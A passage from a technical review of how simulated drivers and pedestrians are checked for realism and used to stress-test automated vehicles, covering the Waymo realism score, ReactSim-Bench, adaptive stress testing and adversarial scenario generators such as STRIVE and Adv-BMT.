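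Timing is another weakness of language models. In the merging experiment described earlier, neither of the two models matched the way people controlled a car's speed. Handing a tool to a robot is a harder task, because a difference of a fifth of a second can determine whether the person's fingers are still in the gripper when it closes. Until someone has compared a language model's timing with that of people doing the same task, testers should use the model to decide what the simulated user wants and says, and take the delays and hand movements from measurements of people.

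## Checking simulated behaviour against real behaviour

A simulated person can look convincing but still behave wrongly in the one situation that determines a test's result, so testers need to compare its behaviour with that of real people. The weakest evidence comes from measuring how far a simulated road user strays from a single recorded path, and the strongest from putting real people and the model in the same difficult situation many times.

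### Distance from the recorded path

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between a road user's simulated and recorded positions, averaged over all *T* time steps:

ADE = (1/*T*) × Σ |simulated position − recorded position|

The average distance between the simulated and recorded paths is easy to calculate, but it counts any departure from the recording as an error, even if a real driver might have done the same. Suppose half the drivers on a slip road speed up and merge ahead of a lorry, while the other half slow down and merge behind it, and the two paths are 20 metres apart on average. A simulated driver who picks one of these paths at random, with equal probability, matches the recording half the time and is otherwise 20 metres out, so the average error is 10 metres. A simulated driver who always takes the midpoint has the same average error, despite hitting the side of the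 lorry every time.

Researchers often run the model several times and measure the error of only the run closest to the recording, a measure called minADE (minimum average displacement error). With 32 runs, a realistic model whose driving varies between runs will almost certainly match the recording at least once and have an error near zero, while a model that is 10 metres off in every run will still have an error of 10 metres. But minADE ignores the other 31 runs, so the car could leave the road in all of them without affecting the result.

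*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) compares these measures with a broader realism score for entries in the challenge's first year. The winning model, MVTE, had a higher realism score than MTR+++ despite its larger ADE (3.86 metres against 2.13). Across the entries, a low minADE tended to go with a high realism score, but a low ADE did not.

Displacement is an even worse guide once a simulated scene has diverged from the recording. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driver who suddenly faces a crash should not necessarily swerve back to the recorded path. In its experiments, using minADE as a training reward for SMART, the token model described earlier, did not improve SMART's realism score.

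A useful check of simulated drivers has to cover how they drive as well as whether they crash, because a simulated car can avoid causing collisions by never moving.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares a recording with the range of behaviour that a model produces. Waymo's *Sim Agents* gives the current rules. For each scene, the model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It must then simulate the next 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It does this 32 times, so each recorded future is compared with 32 simulated ones. The test set contains 44,920 scenes.

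Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload the resulting paths. Waymo's software then calculates ten features for the road users, in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the rate of turning and how fast that rate changes.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest road user, collisions, and time to collision for vehicles.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge, leaving the road, and driving through a red light.

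For each feature, the software sorts the simulated values into a histogram. It then looks up how common each of the real road user's values was in the simulation. If *p*₁ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the first real value, *p*₂ the share for the next real value, and so on, the feature's score is

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

Consider the speed of one merging car. Its 32 rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds. Suppose that 10% of them are between 10 and 15 metres per second, 60% between 15 and 20, and 30% between 20 and 25. (The real histograms have 20 bins, according to Ahmadi and colleagues.) The recorded car spent 60 of its 80 steps in the 15–20 bin and 20 steps in the 20–25 bin, so

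score = 0.6^(60/80) × 0.3^(20/80) = 0.50

A model that copied the recorded car exactly in all 32 rollouts would have 75% of its speeds in one bin and 25% in the other. Its score would be 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25 = 0.57. Even a perfect copy scores below 1 because the histogram pools all 80 steps and discards their order. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver could slow down a second earlier or later than the real one without penalty. But it also means a car that speeds up before merging can have the same speed score as one that speeds up afterwards.

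Collisions are scored more simply, by whether each rollout contains a collision for that road user. If the real car did not crash and the simulated car crashes in 8 of 32 rollouts, the simulated car's collision score is 24/32, or 0.75.

Finally, the software takes a weighted average of the features. The results that Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list from the 2025 version of the challenge fit these weights:

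realism = 0.20 × motion + 0.45 × interaction + 0.35 × map

| Simulated traffic | Motion | Interaction | Map | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| VBD | 0.4169 | 0.7819 | 0.8137 | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
| Exact copies of the recording | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

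SMART-R1 is a version of SMART fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Ahmadi and colleagues report a slightly higher score for their fine-tuned SMART, 0.7867, but they gave every model full marks for obeying traffic lights. Scored the same way, TrajTok gets 0.7861 and SMART with CAT-K training gets 0.7856.

Scores from different years are not comparable. MVTE scored 0.645 in the 2023 paper and 0.747 in Ahmadi and colleagues' table because the scoring and its weights had changed. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* reports that the collision and off-road calculations were corrected in December 2023, and the 2025 version added traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

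### What a gain of 0.02 is worth

As mentioned at the start, Cornelisse complained that nobody can easily tell how much better a score of 0.78 is than 0.76. A difference of 0.02 is certainly not due to chance, because the standard error of Ahmadi and colleagues' scores on the validation scenes is about 0.0003. Their lead of 0.0006 over TrajTok is much less certain.

On the scale in the table, a gain of 0.02 is about 5% of the distance from constant-speed traffic to exact copies of the recording, and more than a quarter of the distance from a score of 0.76 to those copies. A tester cannot tell from the gain what has changed on the road, because quite different improvements can produce it. Collisions carry a quarter of the total weight, so cutting false collisions from 12% of rollouts to 4% adds about 0.02. To gain as much from motion alone, a model would have to raise its motion score by 0.10,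 which is more than the gap between SMART-R1 and the recordings. A tester should therefore ask for the separate feature scores. About 44% of SMART-R1's remaining shortfall is in the interaction group, which matters most when the simulated traffic has to respond to a vehicle.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score by altering recorded human driving. On scenes without collisions or off-road driving, exact copies scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.454. Adding one collision to every rollout cut the copies' score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed the score, because a rollout counts as one failure however many collisions it contains.

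Cornelisse then checked 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes for errors. In these scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths appeared to involve a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Because the dataset consists of ordinary driving, she attributes nearly all of these collisions to labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car. Lu and colleagues found a similar off-road rate of about 17% in the recordings. A model that copied every human path, but had all apparent collisions and departures from the road deleted from its record, scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

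That result counts less against simulated traffic than against driving software. If the recorded collisions were real, a model that never crashed should lose points for missing part of human behaviour. Montali and colleagues warn entrants against filtering out collisions because some real drivers are distracted. But when most recorded collisions are false, a model loses points for not reproducing crashes that never happened. A small gain near the top of the leaderboard may therefore reflect a closer match to labelling errors.

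*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a score of 0.755 for SMART and 0.725 for self-play drivers anchored to human data, although SMART's cars collided more often and completed fewer of their journeys. SMART's more human patterns of speed and spacing may outweigh the extra collisions in a short test in ordinary traffic. The self-play drivers may be the better choice for a long run, in which every false collision spoils the rest of the scene.

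The score is also becoming less independent of the models it measures. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model to maximise it, and acknowledge that faults in the measure may partly explain why scores have levelled off. Lu and colleagues faced the same risk with a different measure, of how strongly simulated cars responded to a request for lower speed. An early version of their model appeared to respond six times as strongly as the final one, but 76% of its cars had stopped. They therefore report the share of stationary cars and the average speed alongside the measure. Testers can do the same for any model that developers have tuned to a score.

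*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the challenge scores only selected road users, and adds a second check that counts collisions, off-road driving and rule violations among all moving road users. The challenge also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, so a model can score highly without ever simulating a child who steps out from behind a van.

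### Vehicles that leave the recording

During scoring, the entrant's model controls both the automated vehicle and the traffic. Waymo requires separate components for the two so that other driving software could in principle control the vehicle, but none does in the challenge. A model can therefore score highly without ever responding to a vehicle it does not control, although every safety test involves one. Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning a believable response to something that did not happen in the recording, among the requirements that earlier surveys did not fully address.

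*ReactSim-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests this directly. Zhang and colleagues chose nuPlan scenes in which other vehicles were close to the automated one, and used the driving program Diffusion Planner to generate 16 alternative paths for it in each scene. They discarded paths that stayed too close to the recorded one, left the road, exceeded the vehicle's physical limits or caused no conflict, then selected from the rest by hand. The selected paths had to let the other drivers avoid a collision by behaving reasonably.

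This left 2,636 scenes of 8 seconds. In 937, the automated vehicle follows roughly its recorded route but goes faster or slower, or stops. In 900, it moves sideways, such as by changing lane, and in 799 it heads in a different direction, such as by taking another turn at a junction. Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic around these new paths. The traffic collided with the vehicle in 83% of scenes, and time to collision fell below half a second in 98%.

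The main measure counts the simulated vehicles that cause a collision with the automated one. A simulated vehicle is at fault if its front bumper strikes the automated vehicle, if it hits the automated vehicle when the latter is stationary, or if it had already left the road. It is not at fault if it had stopped or if the automated vehicle came from behind. The table compares the average count per scene with the count when each model controls every vehicle, as in the Waymo challenge. MTR predicts where road users will go, and the other models are the token and diffusion models described earlier.

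| Model | ADE | Collisions, model controls every vehicle | Collisions, automated vehicle leaves the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.9829 |

All the models do much better than replay. But with SMART, at-fault collisions rise from one in 80 scenes to one in seven, and the other two token models worsen even more sharply.

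Between the columns, the model stops controlling the automated vehicle and that vehicle starts provoking a conflict, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributes. A further run with the automated vehicle outside the model's control but still on its recorded path would separate the two effects. The scenes were also designed to contain conflicts, so one collision in seven is not an estimate of how often SMART's cars would hit a vehicle in ordinary traffic.

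#### Why realism and reaction come apart

A model that controls every vehicle can avoid collisions by coordinating them. For example, it can slow the car behind a gap as it sends the automated vehicle into it. When other software drives the automated vehicle, the model has to detect the manoeuvre and respond, and its training recordings contain few examples of a vehicle pulling out unexpectedly. Staying close to the recorded path improves the model's realism score but can severely lower its reaction score.

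One scene shows this on a slip road. The automated vehicle joins the main road earlier than it did in the recording, so the car behind has to give way. CTG's car hardly changes its behaviour and hits the vehicle. CAT-K's car brakes, but not enough. TrajTok's car slows in time.

How often a model replans can also push the two scores in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally reacted better when they replanned more than once a second, because they received information about the automated vehicle's actions sooner. Earlier research on the Waymo challenge found better realism when models replanned less than once every two seconds, since each new plan adds a little error. If a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second replans every two seconds, and the vehicle ahead brakes just after the car has made its plan, the car travels 40 metres before it can respond.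 A tester who copies the settings from a realism leaderboard may therefore end up with simulated traffic that reacts slowly.

MTR and CTG show most clearly that rankings by realism and by collisions can differ. MTR is further than CTG from the recordings in both position and motion, but causes less than a quarter as many collisions when the automated vehicle departs from its path. However, 14% of MTR's steering movements are physically infeasible, and it comes dangerously close to the automated vehicle far more often than SMART does. Zhang and colleagues also cite CAT-K, which is more realistic than SMART but collides slightly more often. The difference is about two collisions over the whole benchmark, too few to support any conclusion.

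#### The missing human yardstick

*ReactSim-Bench* always treats fewer collisions as a better result. Real people sometimes look away, misjudge a gap or brake too late, even when a collision is avoidable. If one driver in 50 would fail to avoid the vehicle in these scenes, an accurate model would have about 0.02 collisions per scene, but the benchmark would rank a model with none higher. A system under test that pulls out recklessly would then look safer than it is, because the simulated drivers would be too careful to hit it.

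Nobody knows how often human drivers would collide in these situations, because no real driver ever faced the automated vehicle's invented paths. The benchmark can show that a model collides implausibly often, but not that it collides as rarely as it should or brakes when a person would.

The fault rule also misses a simulated car that brakes sharply for no reason in front of the automated vehicle, because the car is not at fault if the automated vehicle runs into it. The separate check on acceleration detects this only if the braking exceeds 6 metres per second squared, and braking at 5 is an emergency stop for many drivers. The measures of conflict with the automated vehicle cover only other vehicles, so a model's score doesn't indicate whether its pedestrians and cyclists would respond to it.

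### Recordings from new places

A model can do well in testing because it has learned how people drive in general or because it has learned the roads in its training data. If developers split their recordings at random, the same junction may appear in both the training and test scenes. They can prevent this by withholding a whole city. They train the model on recordings from other places, run it on the withheld city's map, and use that city's recordings only to score the result.

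Wang and colleagues did this for NOMAD, the self-play method that adapts drivers to a new map, setting aside 800 scenes in each city for scoring. Their results also show that a realism score can badly understate a failure. Before adaptation, the Boston network scored only moderately lower on realism in Singapore than cars that retraced human paths, yet more than half of its cars never reached their destinations. Any check in a new city should therefore include a plain measure of success, such as the share of cars that complete their route.

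The check is harder to pass if the test scenes also come from a different dataset than the training data. *TerraZero* (2026) describes simulated drivers trained on nuPlan's maps and scored on Waymo's scenes, which were recorded by another company's vehicles and have different labelling errors. If a model is still realistic after such a change, its realism probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one set of sensors. A tester preparing for a new town needs far fewer recordings to check a model this way than to train one, because the recordings only have to show whether the model is wrong.

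### Recordings of conflicts

Recordings from a new city still consist mostly of ordinary driving. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's dataset has few examples of rare events, and suggest collecting more recordings of real close calls and collisions. Searching existing data for collisions would not help much on its own, because most of the results would be labelling errors and somebody would have to check each one.

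How testers select the conflicts affects the result. If they collect only recordings in which time to collision fell below one second, they leave out drivers who saw the danger early and braked before it became acute, so a model that matched the sample would react too slowly. It is better to select by cause, for example every case in which a car cut in less than 15 metres ahead while travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. The sample then includes both good and bad responses. The tester starts the simulation just before the cut-in and compares when simulated and real drivers begin to brake, how hard they brake and how often they collide.

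Even a good collection may be too small to show precisely how often people crash. If 6 of 200 drivers hit the car that cut in, the best estimate is 3%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. A model that crashes in 2% of runs and one that crashes in 5% would both fit the data. Braking times are more informative in a small sample, because every driver who brakes provides one.

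### People in driving and pedestrian simulators

Displacement error compares a model with a recording, which shows only what one person did in one situation. In an experiment, researchers can present many people with the same approaching car and see how their responses vary. They can also create emergencies that are rare on real roads or would be unethical to stage there, and can change one thing at a time, such as the car's speed. If people respond to the change and the model doesn't, the model is wrong.

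In the simplest design, every participant encounters the same scripted vehicle. This works for testing how a driver reacts to a sudden cut-in, but not for testing negotiation, because the script cannot respond to the participant. For negotiation, the experimenter links two simulators so that two people can respond to each other, as in the Leeds experiment with drivers and pedestrians described earlier, and then replaces one or both of them with the model. The comparison must include collisions as well as typical gaps, as the merging experiment with language models showed.

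Trials by the same person resemble one another, so the tester should divide the data by participant and use some people's data only for the final check of the model. For the same reason, a large number of trials can make a result look more precise than it is. If 3% of the 1,280 encounters in the linked Leeds experiment had ended in a collision, a calculation that treated the encounters as independent would put the uncertainty at about one percentage point either way. But those encounters came from only 32 pairs, who each met 40 times, so the true uncertainty could be considerably larger.

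Asking people to watch simulated traffic and judge how human it looks is a weaker method. Viewers can spot obvious faults, such as cars that jerk or drive through each other, but they cannot tell whether the traffic would respond to their own driving. The method is also slow, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite a finding that ranking simulated traffic can take a person more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds a scene, one pass through Waymo's test set would take about 500 hours. Having a person drive among the simulated cars provides better evidence, because the experimenter can compare the gaps the driver accepts and the braking the driver causes with what happens among human drivers.

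Participants in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so they may take risks that they would avoid on a road. They may also pay more attention because someone is watching. An experimenter can check for these effects by including an ordinary situation for which road recordings exist. If participants accept much smaller gaps in traffic than people do at a similar real junction, they probably also act too boldly in simulated emergencies, and a model that matches their behaviour will do the same.

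## Generating rare, careless and hostile behaviour

Recordings contain few examples of a driver who stops dead at the end of a slip road or a child who runs after a ball, so testers have to create such behaviour. They can script it by hand, use a program to search for it, or describe it in words to a language model. A crash in a test is useful to developers only if a real person might behave that way and a competent driver could have avoided the collision. Search programs often find crashes that fail one of these conditions.

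### Hand-written scenes and parameter sweeps

A script fixes what the simulated person does and when. For example, a car on a slip road might pull out when the system under test is 15 metres behind, then brake at 3 metres per second squared. Scripts are easy to repeat and explain, so they suit dangers that testers already know about. But *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) argues that writing them takes considerable expertise and that the results are often unrealistic or hard to scale up.

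A parameter sweep reruns one script with many combinations of settings. Seven gaps, five speed differences, five braking rates and five lane-change durations give 875 runs. Three more settings with five values each bring the total to more than 109,000. The milder combinations need to be run as well as the worst one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that passing the worst case generally doesn't show that an automated vehicle will pass the others, although tests of hardware and real-time systems often rely on that assumption. For example, a vehicle might brake hard and stay in its lane when a car cuts in 10 metres ahead, but swerve and hit someone in the next lane when the gap is 20 metres.

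A sweep also cannot cover behaviour that changes from moment to moment. A pedestrian who chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back has about a trillion possible sequences in six seconds. Testers need a way to find the dangerous sequences without trying every sequence.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way in which a system can fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the objective as choosing actions that

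maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

Each *s* is the state of the simulation at one time step, and each *a* is what the search program controls at that step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. *E* is the set of failures, such as collisions, and *P* is the probability of the whole sequence. Maximising the probability is meant to keep the behaviour believable. If a pedestrian could cause a crash either by drifting slightly to the left or by sprinting at the bonnet, the search selects the drift because it is more probable.

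Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, took the method from tests of aircraft collision-avoidance systems and applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the search program chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It then received a score:

- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian, if the run ended without a collision
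- −log(1 + *M*) for every other step, where *M* measures how far the chosen action was from normal, in standard deviations

The program learns from its scores by reinforcement learning. The distance term in the score rewards near misses, so the program improves before it finds its first crash.

The score only approximates the objective. Suppose the pedestrian can reach the car's path through one jolt of three standard deviations or through nine nudges of a third of a standard deviation each. If the accelerations follow a bell curve, the nudges are about 55 times as probable as the jolt. But the score deducts 2.6 points for the nudges and only 1.4 for the jolt, so the less natural movement scores better. Testers can avoid this by scoring the logarithm of the probability itself. They also need a better model of normal behaviour, since the pedestrian in this experiment kept walking in a straight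 line, apart from random changes.

The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, adapted to stop for pedestrians in the road but to ignore anyone who had not yet reached it. In one scene, a pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and the search caused a crash by making them turn towards the car. In another, the pedestrian started 4 metres away and was hit just by continuing to walk. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the first crash and the car for the second, and suggested that the car should look beyond the kerb. They also blamed a pedestrian for the crash in a third scene, which had two pedestrians. Reinforcement learning needed about 600 times fewer simulation steps than an older search method in the first scene and 1,600 times fewer in the third. In the second, where the crash was easy to find, it needed about half as many.

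#### Crashes caused by the pedestrian

The search does not favour crashes that reveal a fault in the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used it to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, where a failure meant that two road users came too close together. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved towards it.

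One remedy was to reward failures that differed from those already found. The search then returned 15 failures that a pedestrian caused, six in which the second car followed too closely and four in which the leading car braked too little. The other remedy was to count a collision only if the car had broken a rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules for assigning blame. In a scene with one pedestrian, most of the resulting crashes involved improper driving for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into someone who had walked out in front of it.

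These rules cover only the car's response after the situation has become dangerous. Approaching too fast doesn't count as a fault, so a search that relies on these rules can discard crashes that slower driving would have prevented.

#### Stress testing a commercial truck

Most early experiments tested simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scene, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's measurements of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, while the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of its runs. Adaptive stress testing, once trained, made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs.

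That percentage measures how well the search works, not how dangerous the truck is. The search also kept repeating one pattern of errors. A second method repeatedly trained a diffusion model on the most dangerous 30% of its own runs. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and needed less improbable errors. Both methods searched over sensor errors, so the experiment shows that such searches can find failures in commercial software, but not how that software copes with careless people.

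### Checking whether anyone could have avoided the crash

A simple test of avoidability compares the distance available with the distance needed to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A vehicle that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 8 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a little over 9 metres from 20 mph. If a child runs into the road 12 metres ahead, the vehicle hits the child at about 22 mph if it was travelling at 30 mph, but stops with more than 2 metres to spare if it was travelling at 20 mph.

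If the scene starts when the child runs out, with the vehicle already doing 30 mph, the check labels the crash unavoidable. If it starts 3 seconds earlier, while the child is playing with a ball on the pavement, the vehicle has time to slow down. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which most passengers would tolerate, brings it down to 20 mph by the time the child runs out. It is also nearly 19 metres away instead of 12, because it has covered less ground. The child does the same thing in both versions, but the crash is easily avoidable in the second. The reference driver is used to judge whether a careful driver would have slowed down.

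The starting point of a test matters even if the vehicle never changes its approach speed. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car starts 35 metres from a crossing at 11.7 metres per second, and a pedestrian walks towards its lane at 1.5 metres per second from 4 metres away. The car needs 14.4 metres to stop under the assumptions above, so it has ample room. But if it is 1.8 metres wide and doesn't respond until the pedestrian enters its path, it will be less than 11 metres away and too close to stop. A tester who started the scene at that moment would excuse the car for not stopping in time, even though it had failed to respond as the pedestrian approached the road.

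The same problem affects checks that use the braking needed just before impact. Warner and colleagues classed four of the truck's nine crashes as unavoidable because avoiding them required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared. Required braking is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, so it grows without limit as the gap shrinks, and many avoidable crashes look unavoidable just before impact. On average, required braking crossed this threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact, but time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds earlier, at 2.24 seconds before impact, so the truck may have had time to act in between. A more informative measure is the last moment at which braking or steering would have prevented each crash, reported with what the vehicle's sensors could detect by then.

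### Steering realistic traffic towards a crash

The scenarios that adaptive stress testing finds are only as believable as its model of normal behaviour. An alternative is to search within a model trained on real traffic. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called STRIVE. It trains a neural network to represent each vehicle's path over the next six seconds as a short list of numbers, and to turn any such list back into a path. Lists that are common in the training data produce ordinary driving.

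To create a crash, STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the lists step by step. Each adjustment brings a vehicle closer to the system under test, while penalties discourage improbable lists and collisions among the other vehicles. STRIVE gives the most weight to whichever vehicle is already closest to a collision, so it doesn't need to choose the adversary, the vehicle that causes the crash, in advance. A scene with ten vehicles takes six or seven minutes.

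A simple rule-based driving program crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% after STRIVE altered them. A vehicle that replayed its recorded path crashed in 43.7% of altered scenes, presumably because it could not react. STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard as those produced by a method that directly adjusted the acceleration of one chosen car, and they left the drivable area less often (10.8% of cases against 16.5%).

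STRIVE almost removes the penalty for improbable behaviour from the adversary, the vehicle most likely to cause the crash. Rempe and colleagues did this because their training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made crashes hard to produce. The surrounding traffic therefore stays close to the behaviour the network learned, but the adversary's movements only have to be physically possible for a car. A tester should check the adversary's path separately, for instance by comparing its braking and steering with those of real drivers in near misses.

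STRIVE also checks whether each crash was avoidable by searching for a path that would have kept the system under test out of it. It found one in 86.8% of the rule-based program's crashes. The search was most likely to fail on crashes from behind, often because the following driver was negligent. This check is lenient because the search uses the future paths of all other vehicles, so the escape path can swerve before the adversary has done anything unusual, which a real driver would have no reason to do. The check would be fairer if it allowed evasive action only after the first visible sign of trouble, plus a reaction delay.

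Adjusting the driving program's settings on both ordinary and generated scenes cut its crash rate in generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. A program tuned for constant attack may drive worse among normal people. Adding a second group of settings for dangerous moments brought the crash rate back to 4.6% in ordinary scenes and left it at 54.3% in generated ones.

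#### Guided diffusion and reverse prediction

Diffusion models offer the tester more direct control. In *Safe-Sim*, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024) steer the generated traffic with guidance, the technique described earlier, to choose the type of collision and how aggressive the adversary is. They report better realism and control with several driving programs on two datasets. In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) object that the quality of the result depends on already having collision data.

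Liu and colleagues avoid this need by starting with the crash. Their program picks a moment on the tested vehicle's path, places an adversary in contact with the vehicle at a random angle, and predicts backwards how the adversary could have got there. The model uses movement tokens, as SMART does, but has learned to predict the previous half-second as well as the next.

In 500 Waymo scenes, all of Adv-BMT's adversaries hit the vehicle, compared with 53% for STRIVE, 47% for CAT and 58% for SEAL. Adv-BMT's rate is 100% because it builds every scene from a crash. The rate also depends on the vehicle following the path Adv-BMT used to build the crash. A vehicle that brakes a second earlier may never meet the adversary. Training on Adv-BMT's scenes reduced a driving program's collision rate by 20% compared with earlier methods.

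The adversary also hit other traffic in 39% of cases, more than with any of the three rival methods. A crash in which the adversary hits other cars on its way to the target is poor evidence about everyday danger. Adv-BMT rejects adversaries that barely move while they wait for the vehicle, and those that turn too sharply. But its curvature limit of 0.8 per metre allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, while an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. Testers who use such filters should base the limits on the vehicles they are simulating.

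### Suicidal and merely risky pedestrians

A search can produce behaviour very unlike a person's. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated "suicidal pedestrian" to collide with automated vehicles. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, it reproduces none of the ten documented crossing behaviours discussed earlier. It may still expose a software fault, such as losing track of someone who changes direction quickly. But if developers adjust a vehicle until it avoids this pedestrian, the vehicle may start braking for everyone who stands near a kerb.

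Wang's Leeds thesis tests a less extreme approach, which searches for risky timing without changing the pedestrian's behaviour. Wang drew 100 simulated individuals from the Leeds model, each with different perception, decision-making and walking speed. For each one, a program tried 60 starting times for a car, between 6 and 18 seconds from a zebra crossing, and looked for the smallest post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Only eight of the 100 individuals came within 1.5 seconds of the car, and only in some runs, mostly those where it started 6 to 10 seconds away.

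Wang then used these eight cases to choose the distance at which CARLA's built-in driving program makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian. For comparison, Wang also chose the distance using eight random Leeds cases, and again using a rule-based "jaywalker" that can dash, freeze in the road or retreat. The table shows how each version of the program performed with the 100 Leeds individuals at their worst starting times. Hard braking means deceleration of more than 2.5 metres per second squared.

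| Cases used to set the braking distance | Average time between road users | Shortest time | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Eight riskiest Leeds cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random Leeds cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the car overcautious. It braked hard more than twice as often as the car tuned on the riskiest Leeds cases and lost five times as much time, though still only a quarter of a second. It is less certain that tuning on the riskiest cases works better than tuning on random ones, because the 100 test cases included the eight that the car tuned on the riskiest cases had already been tuned on, and these were the hardest part of the test. A fresh sample of pedestrians would give a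 fairer comparison. The study also adjusted only one setting of one simple driving program.

### Language models that follow written intentions

A search program needs a number to maximise, but many odd events are easier to describe in words. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, a person writes an instruction for each unusual road user, and a language model that can also interpret images carries it out. Examples include a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road, a drunk person staggering off the pavement and a delivery rider weaving through traffic. The researchers listed about 80 such types from their own driving experience, dropped those that were hard to simulate, and placed the remaining 50 or so in more than 230 recorded scenes.

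Every 2 seconds, the model receives its instruction, a description and picture of its surroundings, and the result of its last action. For a pedestrian, it returns a direction and a speed, and a separate network trained on recorded pedestrians turns these into a path. For a vehicle, it returns a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and ordinary software carries it out. Vehicles controlled this way scored 0.91 out of 1 for avoiding collisions, but 0.29 when the model generated their paths itself.

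In ten types of scene where a program could check the outcome, the simulated people followed their instructions 88.9% of the time, or 65.3% with a much smaller language model. These figures measure compliance, not how closely the behaviour resembled that of a real drunk person or child. The simulated people also moved at 2 metres per second on average, twice as fast as the people in the nuPlan recordings, though many of the instructions call for running.

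The researchers tested eight driving programs in the scenes most likely to cause collisions. Scores, which combine progress with safety, ranged from 0.24 to 0.65 out of 1. To save computing time, they generated the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them for every program. The pedestrians therefore couldn't react to the car, which is also the main fault of log replay. A pedestrian who ran out just behind one car would run into the path of a slower one. In a second group of scenes, the simulated people reacted live, but evaluating one simple driving program took 15 hours instead of 1.5.

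They react slowly even when run live. A vehicle doing 30 mph covers 27 metres in the 2 seconds between decisions, which is 1.5 times the distance it needs to stop. The method is therefore useful for testing whether a vehicle correctly interprets an unusual situation, such as a police officer directing it into another lane. It is much weaker for close encounters, where the result depends on when someone reacts.

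### Carelessness, rule-breaking and deliberate interference

Models best represent careless people, who fail to notice something or misjudge it. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to look up and how badly pedestrians judge an approaching car, and can build those limits into a model. The eight risky pedestrians in Wang's search came from ordinary variation in such limits. But the thesis acknowledges that the model's data contained no crashes or near-crashes, so the model cannot show how often carelessness ends in injury.

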